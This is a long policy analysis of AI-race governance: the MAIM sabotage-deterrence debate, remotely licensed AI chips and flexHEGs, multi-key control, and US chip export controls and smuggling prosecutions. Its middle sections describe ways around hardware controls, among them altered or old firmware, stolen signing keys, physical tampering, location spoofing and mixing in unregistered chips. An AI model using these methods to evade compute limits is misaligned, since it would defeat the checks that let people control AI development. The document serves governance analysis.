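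Katzke and Futerman therefore favour an agreement with verification, while Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states would keep any agreement not backed by the threat of force. Both arguments depend on rivals recognising the project for what it is. Katzke and Futerman say that it would look quite different from civilian AI. This seems too confident, because companies already build enormous data centres for paying customers and train their best models on the same kind of chips. Delaney adds that many influential people in China doubt that today's methods lead to superintelligence, so Beijing might watch the construction closely and still misjudge it.

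### The ladder of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues set out the attacks as a ladder, from the least to the most provocative:

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, spying on their devices and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, degrading training runs, making chips fail more often |
| Overt cyberattack | Deleting code, disabling data centres or the power plants that supply them |
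| Physical attack | Striking data centres or power plants |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

They think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a developer could escape sabotage by building underground. Construction would take three to five times as long as for an ordinary data centre, the total cost would be several hundred billion dollars, and the owner would still have to worry about hackers and disloyal staff.

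Several measures are meant to keep the standoff from turning into a general war. Governments would explain their escalation ladders to each other in advance, so that nobody mistook a cyberattack on a training run for the start of an invasion. They would put large data centres far from cities. They would also agree not to fortify the data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Inspections would help attackers tell a dangerous project from a chatbot service. The inspector might be an AI that examined a site's code and reported only whether the site complied with the rules.

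The threat of sabotage can deter a government only if five conditions hold. Both sides must know where the red line is and be able to see when someone crosses it. Someone must be able to tell who is responsible for a project or an attack. The sabotage must work, and the means to carry it out must survive until needed. The target must believe the threat. And a government that stays behind the line must be able to expect its rivals to leave it alone.

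### A red line that both sides can see

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to MAIM's critics, proposes recursion as a red line, meaning that a rival may disrupt a project once a huge fleet of AIs is designing the next generation without human help. In April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney had objected in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that nothing in AI development resembles a missile launch. A company can hand over its research to AI a little at a time, so that no single step seems worth a war, a tactic strategists call salami slicing.

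David Abecassis, who later helped write the MIRI draft, argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a recursion is also about the latest point at which anyone could react. An earlier line, set at some level of ability, would catch ordinary products, because a model that programs better is usually better at AI research too. It would also be hard to apply, because developers cannot predict how able their next model will be and they go on improving it after training. A foreign government would have to judge all this from stolen messages.

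Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to reach superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. They also deny that deterrence needs an exact line. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the power grid. But a company's gradual handover of research to AI would be harder for both governments to notice than a sudden blackout. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, wrote in October that the early stages of a recursion are arguably visible already, given how much engineering AI coding agents now do. If they are right, it is hard to say exactly when a rival should have acted.

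Rivals' progress is also hard to observe. Jason Ross Arnold warns in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, that spies who count chips and buildings will miss better algorithms. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025 for this reason. A breakthrough may also come faster than intelligence agencies can report it, and a rival would have to watch at least a dozen American laboratories that work on frontier models, some with several sites. An agency might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a race to superintelligence, or it might overlook a real race.

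Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge these dangers but say that they come with any race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. This is only partly convincing, because a government that misreads a stockpile in an ordinary race will probably spend more on its own AI, while one that has also adopted a policy of sabotage may attack.

Under MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to address poor visibility by threatening sabotage to obtain inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because the threat needs a red line that the attacker can monitor, and the attacker can monitor it only after getting the inspections. Espionage could provide the needed visibility at first. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, an unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone is enough to spy on most AI companies. This would work only as long as the companies stayed easy to hack.

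Abecassis prefers to set the threshold much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which are easier to monitor. The MIRI draft later took the same approach. The drawback is that a state would have to threaten war over a data centre that might be serving customers.

### Attribution

Nuclear deterrence works partly because each side would know who had attacked it. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that this would hold for AI, because an advanced system could imitate another country's code and habits. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because fear of sabotage can deter a developer even if it never learns who the saboteur was.

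Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as an advantage because it gives hackers cover. That cover does help in stopping a project, but they also want the lower steps of the escalation ladder to serve as a warning that worse will follow if the project continues. A developer that mistakes sabotage for a software fault receives no warning, and one that suspects sabotage may blame the wrong country. Russia, for example, could damage an American training run and leave Washington to accuse Beijing.

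The attacker can make a similar mistake about the target, since the owner of a data centre is often not the one using it.

### Whether sabotage would work

Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier AI is currently easy to damage. The hardware is concentrated in huge, hot buildings, security at most companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Abecassis accepts that sabotage would slow a project but doubts that it would stop one. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and go back to the last good copy of the model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment, probably damaged only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis describes, American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects,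 and both sides carried on at a slower pace. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which unrestricted espionage, cyberwar or even missile strikes halted development.

The most practical objection to MAIM came from RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), published in the month MAIM appeared, argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr repeats the point in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from early 2026.

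Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A developer under threat would have to divert money from research to protection, and might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. Delay alone may even be enough for MAIM's main purpose. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. A six-month setback to the leading American projects would have wiped out that lead and the prospect of a monopoly. It would not have enforced a compute cap, though, because both countries would have gone on training larger models.

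The ability to sabotage also has to last until the end of the race. The RAND critics point out that a state which reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks it can then block the attack. A formal model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps to explain why this matters. In a nuclear standoff, striking first makes sense only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

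where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation if that fails, and I is a fixed cost of trying. Take I as 1 and D as 100. With a 90 per cent chance of success, the prize has to be worth about 12, but with a 10 per cent chance it has to be worth 910. An arsenal that can survive a first strike therefore makes attack a very bad bet. In the model's AI race, the loser has no such arsenal, because the winner dominates it in every field. A rival that wants to deter the leader has to do so before the leader finishes.

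### Whether anyone would believe the threat

A country that threatens to bomb an American data centre must consider how America would respond. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the US government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might rather risk American superintelligence than nuclear war. Most people also regard training a model as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as an outrage, so a government would find it hard to prepare its public for an attack.

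Hendrycks and Khoja expect opinion to change once officials understand the stakes, noting that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They answer the RAND complaint that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive" by saying that those words better describe the bid for dominance, which could count as an act of war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over "ostensibly harmless activity". Still, they think either might take the risk if it could plainly see an intelligence explosion under way on the other side. That would make the threat of sabotage most credible when little time remained to carry it out.

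Rehman and colleagues also questioned whether sabotage is much of a punishment, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A government loses its project whether it gives the project up or rivals sabotage it, so it may as well try unless trying does it some further harm. Hendrycks and Khoja list such harms: the expense of protecting the project, repeated attacks, and the proof of hostile intent that would justify rivals in going further. This makes the top of the ladder, where attackers threaten things unrelated to AI, more important than its designers suggest. Abecassis regards that kind of punishment as far more dangerous than making a project fail.

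Delaney tried to put numbers on the whole argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

| Step in the argument | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | about 70% |
| If so, China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage | about 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |
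| All three | about 25% |

The multiplication assumes that the steps are largely independent. But Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects America to hit back, so the second and third steps are linked and the total is rough. Other researchers disagree widely about how likely preventive war is. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Hendrycks and colleagues at one extreme and a group of RAND researchers at the other.

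### Restraint towards a rival that complies

A government has little reason to stop a project if rivals will attack anyway. MAIM is weak here because it has no equivalent of the certificate that ends an attack in the MIRI draft. A country that halts a recursion still has its chips and software and could start again within hours, so a nervous rival always has some reason to strike. Delaney expects China would have to limit its own AI in return for an American slowdown, since sabotaging American projects while racing ahead would probably provoke escalation.

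MAIM could also encourage states to strike first. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects to be attacked once it seems close to superintelligence, and so considers attacking first. The RAND critics foresaw "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that nuclear peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the normal response to danger. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they meant the nuclear comparison as a teaching aid. They instead compare MAIM to efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and hope it will hold for some years, until states can build something more stable based on verification.

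Mazarr proposes that the two countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI. Mazarr thinks this could work because superintelligence will probably arrive through many uneven steps, with no single moment at which one country can seize control. Patell and Guest consider a different promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They think rivals might not believe it, because a country that had become dominant would no longer fear the damage to its reputation from breaking its promise, and its leaders or their aims might have changed by then. They suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow. Hendrycks and Khoja think American assurances would not reassure Russia, for example.

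Patell and Guest answer that a promise may not need to be fully believable. A rival may need only a little reassurance to decide against war if it is unsure whether AI can bring dominance, whether America will achieve it, and whether America would abuse it. A promise to refrain from sabotage is easier to trust than a promise about what happens after superintelligence, because the other side can check every month whether its training runs still work.

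### What the scheme rewards

MAIM gives governments a reason to build up the forces that would carry it out. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend a larger stock of cyberattacks, so that states need not resort to missiles. Missiles still make threats of further escalation believable, and a nuclear arsenal helps to discourage the victim from retaliating. The United States and China have all of these. The same forces would be useful for attacking a rival's AI out of commercial or military ambition, and an outsider could not easily tell whether an attack was meant for that or for deterrence.

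Each government also gains by protecting its own data centres while its rivals' remain exposed, which undermines the plan to keep data centres vulnerable. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative policy in which the United States would protect its data centres, conceal its progress, and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. RAND researchers have moved towards a similar policy, though with less emphasis on winning. Mazarr proposes hiding, dispersing and defending parts of the American AI industry so that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making the industry more resilient.

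Measures that protect a country's AI training from sabotage also make limits on that training harder to enforce. If the United States spread its training over many protected sites to survive a Chinese attack, inspectors would find a compute cap harder to check and other states would find it harder to impose. Delaney argues that someone who wants MAIM to work should put data centres in remote places and stop short of the very best cybersecurity, so that rivals can look inside, while someone who wants America to be free to race should do the reverse. The second course seems more likely, because few security officials will choose to leave their country's most valuable technology open to foreign hackers. It would also favour whichever developer was best at keeping secrets.

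### States without hackers or missiles

Most countries could neither sabotage an American or Chinese project nor protect one of their own, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect them to take part in the standoff. They class "small pariah states" with terrorists as rogue actors that the larger powers should prevent from getting AI chips. They think deterrence works only among rational governments. The governments with the chips would presumably decide which others count as rational.

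A weak country would still benefit if the standoff worked, because neither superpower could then use superintelligence to dominate it or lose control of a superintelligence. But it would have no say in where the red line lay, and it would share the danger if an attack led to war. If it hosted data centres for foreign companies, it might become a target itself, as Gulf countries did when Iran struck data centres there in 2026.

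Russia has a large nuclear arsenal and skilled hackers but a weak AI industry. Delaney thinks it has more reason than China to sabotage others, because it cannot hope to catch up. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that such a country might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. A nuclear power can therefore put pressure on rivals' AI projects without having a frontier model of its own, but countries with neither have less leverage.

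Hendrycks and colleagues also mention joint off-switches, which would let several states shut down a project together. A small state with no air force could use one if the chips' owners agreed to give it a key.

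## AI chips that can be switched off from a distance

If a data centre's chips needed regular permission to keep working, an enforcer could stop them by withholding it, without hacking or bombing the site. Engineers have drafted several designs, the simplest of which would use security features that current chips probably already have. All of these designs would give whoever grants permission power over ordinary users as well as violators.

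### Offline licensing

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) conclude that a chip has to stop by default unless it keeps receiving permission. They reason that the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block a "stop" signal sent over the internet.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes how a manufacturer could add such a system, called offline licensing, by updating a chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it. The system uses digital signatures. A regulator signs each licence with a secret private key, and every chip stores a matching public key, which can check a signature but not create one. The steps are:

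1. The owner sends the regulator the identity number of each chip, by email if necessary.
2. If the regulator approves, it signs a licence for each chip. This is a small file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work.
3. The owner copies the licence to the chip, which needs no internet connection.
4. The chip checks the signature, the identity number and whether the licence number is higher than any it has already used. It then stores that number so that the owner can't use the licence again.
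5. The chip works normally while it counts down the allowance. At zero it halts until it has a new licence.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last an H100 about six days. A chip keeps running until its licence is used up. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of top speed could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in six days and 3 × 10^26 in three months. Nesov guesses that training Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took the latter amount, so a regulator who issued three-month licences might refuse a renewal only after a training run of that size had finished.

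Existing chips may not have room to record many short licences, though. Petrie suggests recording each used licence by burning microscopic fuses, which an owner can't reset, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If it had 100 and burned one per licence, each licence would have to last about 18 days to cover a five-year life. A chip without suitable memory could instead produce a random number each time it started and wait for the regulator to sign it.

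Offline licensing counts a chip's clock cycles, whatever the chip is being used for. Refusing a licence to a data centre would therefore stop a hospital's software running there along with the forbidden training run.

### Ways around a licence

Owners might load altered firmware, or an old version without the licence check. Many chips reject firmware that the manufacturer has not signed and can also block older versions. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 does both. But if the manufacturer signs a version with a security flaw, owners can exploit the flaw on every chip that still accepts that version. Petrie compares the work involved to the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some graphics cards in 2021. A manufacturer can also undo such limits by mistake, as Nvidia did that year when it released a driver that removed the limit from one card.

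An owner could also refuse the update. Petrie suggests requiring it by law, or making it a condition of keeping the warranty and buying more chips. These measures might persuade a cloud company, but a government that already had enough chips for a forbidden run could ignore them.

Stolen signing keys would do more damage. Someone with the regulator's private key could issue unlimited licences, and someone with the manufacturer's could sign firmware that needed no licence at all. Requiring several regulators to sign each licence would help with the first problem but not the second. Owners might also save up licences in case the regulator stopped issuing them. To prevent this, the regulator could require signed proof from each chip that it had used its previous licence.

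An attacker could also tamper with the chip physically, for example by interfering with the wires that carry the cycle count. Petrie thinks such attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. That would probably deter a smuggler, but a state with its own chip industry could afford the equipment and the engineers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a sturdier design, also by Petrie, that spreads thousands of small security blocks across a chip. Each block controls circuitry that the chip needs and shuts it off when permission runs out. Only newly designed chips could have these blocks, and older chips would take years to wear out.

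### Checking where a chip is

A regulator can check a chip's rough location by timing its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its private key and sends back. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres from the server. Real networks are slower, so the result is usually only precise enough to identify a country. An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer. However, Scher and Thiergart warn that an owner who extracted the chip's private key could fake its location, for example by having a computer in Singapore answer for a chip in Shenzhen.

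*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes adding these checks through a firmware update. But *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that many chips already in use lack the firmware this requires. Developers are also getting better at combining different kinds of chip in one training run. An owner could therefore add old, unregistered chips to new, registered ones and exceed a cap without the regulator noticing.

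*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests designing the next generation of chips to work only while they can prove where they are, which would turn a location check into an off-switch. This would stop a smuggled chip, but not a forbidden training run in a permitted country. If the permitted countries were the United States and its allies, their developers could exceed the cap while every chip reported its correct location.

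### Limiting the links between chips

Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust its weights, while answering users' questions requires them to exchange much less. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside. These chips could send out text but could not efficiently join a larger training run.

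A data centre could limit the links between groups of chips by using slower cables, but inspectors would have to make sure that nobody replaced them later. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, also cite work by Google DeepMind that trained a model of similar quality with about a hundredth of the usual traffic between groups. They conclude that limits on links may soon lose much of their value and should only supplement controls on total compute.

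### A second processor to watch the first

Petrie and colleagues want to replace these partial controls with flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. A manufacturer would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, through which all data entering or leaving the chip would pass. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also burn fuses to ruin the chip.

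FlexHEGs could enforce a compute cap directly. Each device would attach a signed receipt to its results, recording the number of operations used to produce them, and the next device would add its own. The receipts for a finished model would add up to its total training compute. A developer could prove that the total was below 10^25 FLOP without revealing anything else about the model, and the devices could block any operation that would exceed the cap. Unlike offline licensing, this would allow other work in the building to continue.

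But a developer might disguise the results of earlier computation as ordinary training data, so that the devices don't count that computation toward the total. Petrie and colleagues think this can probably be solved. They also expect devices to need new firmware about every three months, and to stop working if they don't get it. A device could instead fall back to a basic mode that always allows small jobs, but this would be hard to build into early versions.

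### The Compute Pause Button

Al Ramiah and colleagues combine these methods in what they call a Compute Pause Button. An international body or national regulators would give each chip a limited compute budget and renew it on request, perhaps automatically in normal times. To pause large training runs, they would stop renewing the budgets. To cover gaps, a registry would track chips from the factory so that fewer escaped licensing, cloud companies would have to identify their customers, and governments would limit chip production and exports. Limits on cluster size would make it harder to split a forbidden run into many small ones. Some chips would encrypt finished models so that nobody could run them elsewhere without a key.

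The proposal starts with firmware and network limits and leaves flexHEGs for later. Its early versions would therefore have the least protection against tampering:

| Method | Estimated development time | Resistance to tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing through firmware | 3 months for a prototype, 6 for a robust version, up to 12 to deploy | Low |
| Limits on links | Under a year | Medium |
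| Encrypting finished models | 1 to 5 years | High, with secure hardware |
| FlexHEGs | Several years | High |

Petrie expected chips with licensing built into the hardware to take two to four years. Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about flexHEGs. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

These estimates assume that manufacturers cooperate, but they have had little reason to. Most of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared leave out offline licensing. In April 2026, two years after Petrie's paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described enforcement built into chips as largely theoretical.

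A remote shutdown would stop only chips whose firmware requires a licence to run. Owners who had installed that firmware would have to pause, while a hidden project with older or altered chips could continue and catch up.

### China, Nvidia and the Chip Security Act

In May 2025 members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to detect whether exported AI chips had been smuggled to China. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited the lawmakers' calls for tracking and American experts' claims that Nvidia already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely. It published no evidence that the H20 contained location tracking or a remote shutdown feature, and Nvidia denied that its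 chips had backdoors.

David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, followed this with a blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a kill switch is a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile states could exploit. One of his examples was the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the US government promoted in the 1990s. Researchers found security flaws in it. Reber accepted monitoring software that customers choose to use.

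The security objection is strongest against a switch that responds to a stop signal, because a hacker who learned the signal could shut down many chips at once. Offline licensing has no such signal, although an attack that kept the regulator from issuing licences would eventually shut down the chips too. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers would rather buy chips that nobody else can turn off.

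Under the version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026, the Commerce Department would have a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The department could choose location checks by signal or on-site audits, and the bill does not require a kill switch. Laiba Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the audits need only be "periodic", so an owner might know when to hide chips.

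The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* in November that Nvidia staff had privately said they could meet the requirements (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says*, 2026). Nvidia did not comment on his account. In December 2025 Nvidia had announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that monitors chips across data centres and could show which country they were in.

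By 9 December 2026, negotiators had put language from the act into the annual defence bill, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026). Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the bill still had to go through the House Rules Committee and final votes in both chambers. It will probably pass, since Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century.

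### Who holds the keys

If the United States alone signed the licences, it could shut down any licensed data centre in the world by not renewing its licence. It would not need to prove a violation, and it could go on licensing its own developers above the cap. It could therefore enforce the cap selectively, at almost no military risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that many states would find such an arrangement unacceptable.

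Petrie thinks chip companies should not decide who gets a licence, because they might avoid refusals that would bring bad publicity. But a manufacturer has a great deal of power even if it never issues a licence, because in Petrie's design it signs the firmware, which contains the regulator's public key. A new version could replace that key or remove the licence check. The US government might order Nvidia to produce such a version, whichever countries officially signed the licences. States that wanted joint control would therefore also have to share control of the key that signs the firmware.

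Suppose that *n* states hold keys and a licence needs *k* signatures. Then *n* − *k* + 1 of them can stop a chip by refusing to sign. With three states, the possibilities are:

| Signatures needed | Refusals needed to stop a chip | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Each state can keep its own chips running |
| 2 | 2 | Any two states can shut down the third |
| 3 | 1 | Each state can shut down all the others |

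If one state's signature is enough to license chips to keep running, no single government can abuse the switch, but a state that holds a key and wants to break the cap can license its own chips. If every state with a key must sign, the cap binds them too. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) compare this mutual veto to a less violent form of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects. A country that was behind in AI could use its veto to make the leader slow down or share its technology, without needing a large air force.

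The veto would also reward a state that secretly found a way to bypass the controls on its own chips. It could refuse to sign for anyone else, stopping its rivals' chips while its own kept working. To reduce this danger, Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring all keyholders to approve new rules but letting a majority extend the old ones when talks fail. With three keyholders, two could still shut everything down to force concessions from the third. If a single state could grant extensions, it might secretly keep old, looser rules running on chips it had reported lost.

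Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask whether two rival powers would keep such an agreement. They set the value of keeping it at 1 and the value of losing the race at 0. Neither side gains by cheating first if

W × (1 − c) × p < 1

where W is the value of winning the race, c is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe for both, and p is the chance that the first to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. If W is 1.5 and c is 10 per cent, the agreement holds as long as p is below 74 per cent.

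Rules locked into the chips could raise p, the cheat's chance of winning, because the honest side would need time to free its own chips after discovering the cheating. If p rose to 90 per cent, the agreement would hold only if the chance of catastrophe were above 26 per cent. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that an agreement which uses chips only to verify compliance would probably be more stable, since the honest side could respond at once. But without the off-switch, enforcement would depend on sanctions or force.

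### What a buyer state can do

A country that imports chips can refuse those with a remote off switch if it has another supplier. In August 2025, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had urged companies to avoid Nvidia's H20. China has its own chipmakers, but most countries would have to choose among foreign suppliers or keep using older chips, which would fall further behind every year.

A buyer could also ask for a share of control. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could jointly hold one key. A buyer could instead accept flexHEGs only for verification, with no forced updates, so that nobody abroad could stop the chips.

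Any such promise would depend on what was inside the device. Aarne and Petrie recommend an open design and tests on random samples. Testing one chip in 1,000 would give a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one from a batch of 1,000 altered chips. But a backdoor in the design would be in every chip, and testers might see it without recognising it.

Another possible design gives each device two security processors, one from each rival bloc, and locks the device if the two disagree. Neither bloc could then secretly permit forbidden work. But either could presumably lock the device by making its own processor disagree, so a country outside both blocs would depend on two foreign powers instead of one.

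*The Closing Window* recommends limiting direct chip sales to small buyers and renting them computing power in large, trackable data centres instead. The data centre's operator can cut off a customer's access without any special hardware.

States that can make AI chips could also escape the controls by producing new chips without them. Aarne and Petrie expect this to happen gradually enough for others to react, and note that no single country has the whole supply chain for frontier chips. A country with no chip industry would have only its old chips and any licences it had saved.

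## American chip export controls and the 2026 order against Anthropic

The United States already limits other countries' access to computing power without using off-switches in the chips. Companies need a licence from the US Commerce Department to send advanced AI chips to China, and the department can refuse. These export controls are the only large system of compute limits in force. They restrict who may have the chips but do not cap the computing power used in a training run, so they leave developers in the United States free to train models of any size.

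### Why one country can run the controls

Nvidia, an American company, designs most frontier AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes the processors, as it makes almost all advanced logic chips, and joins them to stacks of fast memory in a step called advanced packaging. Koopmanschap and Barten write that TSMC's packaging has no current alternative at a comparable scale. The memory comes from just three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Only ASML in the Netherlands builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that chipmakers need to print the finest circuits.

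Most of these companies are foreign, so the United States has to apply its law abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan counts as American for export purposes if the factory used certain American technology, software or equipment, and every advanced factory still needs them. The United States also needs help from its allies, such as the Dutch government, which has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, after American lobbying.

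Chip factories can't always tell who their real customer is. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a processor matching one TSMC had made for Sophgo turned up in a Huawei AI chip. American rules now require factories to presume that an advanced chip ordered by an unapproved designer is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise.

### The rules and their reversals

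Washington has tightened the controls since 2022, but not steadily:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US restricts sales of its best AI chips to China. Nvidia designs slower versions for Chinese buyers |
| October 2023 | The US restricts the slower versions too. Nvidia designs the H20 |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and some model weights |
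| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires a licence for the H20 |
| May 2025 | It announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| August 2025 | It agrees to license the H20 in return for 15 per cent of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Trump says Nvidia may sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent going to the government |
| November 2026 | A new rule restricts chips that Chinese companies use remotely, and formally repeals the Diffusion Rule |

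The two revenue deals are hard to reconcile with the idea that the controls exist only for security, because a payment to the US Treasury doesn't make a chip any less dangerous to sell to China.

The November rule addresses renting chips. A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's chips could still use them over the internet in a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know it will supply "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

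"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At 40 per cent of top speed, 760 H100s would take 38 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI draft, and 31 years to reach the 3 × 10^26 FLOP that Nesov guesses for Anthropic's Fable 5.0. The rule would stop a Chinese company from renting enough chips in one place to train a frontier model, but would allow training runs that the MIRI draft would ban.

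A customer might rent 700 chips from each of many data centres. The rule counts data centres as one if they are networked to work together, but the exporter has to know about the link. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media. These systems run on the same kinds of chips as language models, so someone has to check what the customer is really doing. Data centres that already serve restricted customers have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence.

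Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, warns in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status under American export rules. The new licence requirement does not apply to companies with an American parent if the exporter reports the transaction. Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company could.

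### Smugglers and prosecutors

Estimates of chip smuggling are rough. In 2025, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

On 8 December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into a smuggling network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Investigators seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. Alan Hao Hsu, who owned a company near Houston, had pleaded guilty and faced up to ten years in prison, and prosecutors charged two other men. Prosecutors said members of the network had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. On the same day, Trump announced that the government would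 let China buy H200s, one of the two chips in the case.

At the H100's launch price of $34,000, $160 million would buy about 4,700 chips, around 3 per cent of the middle estimate for 2024. Chinese companies need far more than that to compete at the frontier, but 4,700 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in six days. An export-control system can tolerate losses of this size, but they would be serious under a low compute cap because the hidden chips would be enough for a forbidden training run.

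In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the American server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders, with conspiring to divert servers to China. The prosecutors alleged that a company in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion of servers as a front for Chinese customers. If the allegations are true, the scheme was far larger than the Texas one and involved a major supplier's own staff.

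The most politically damaging case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that buys Nvidia's chips. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have asked for records to find out whether officials mishandled an investigation into chips diverted through Singapore.

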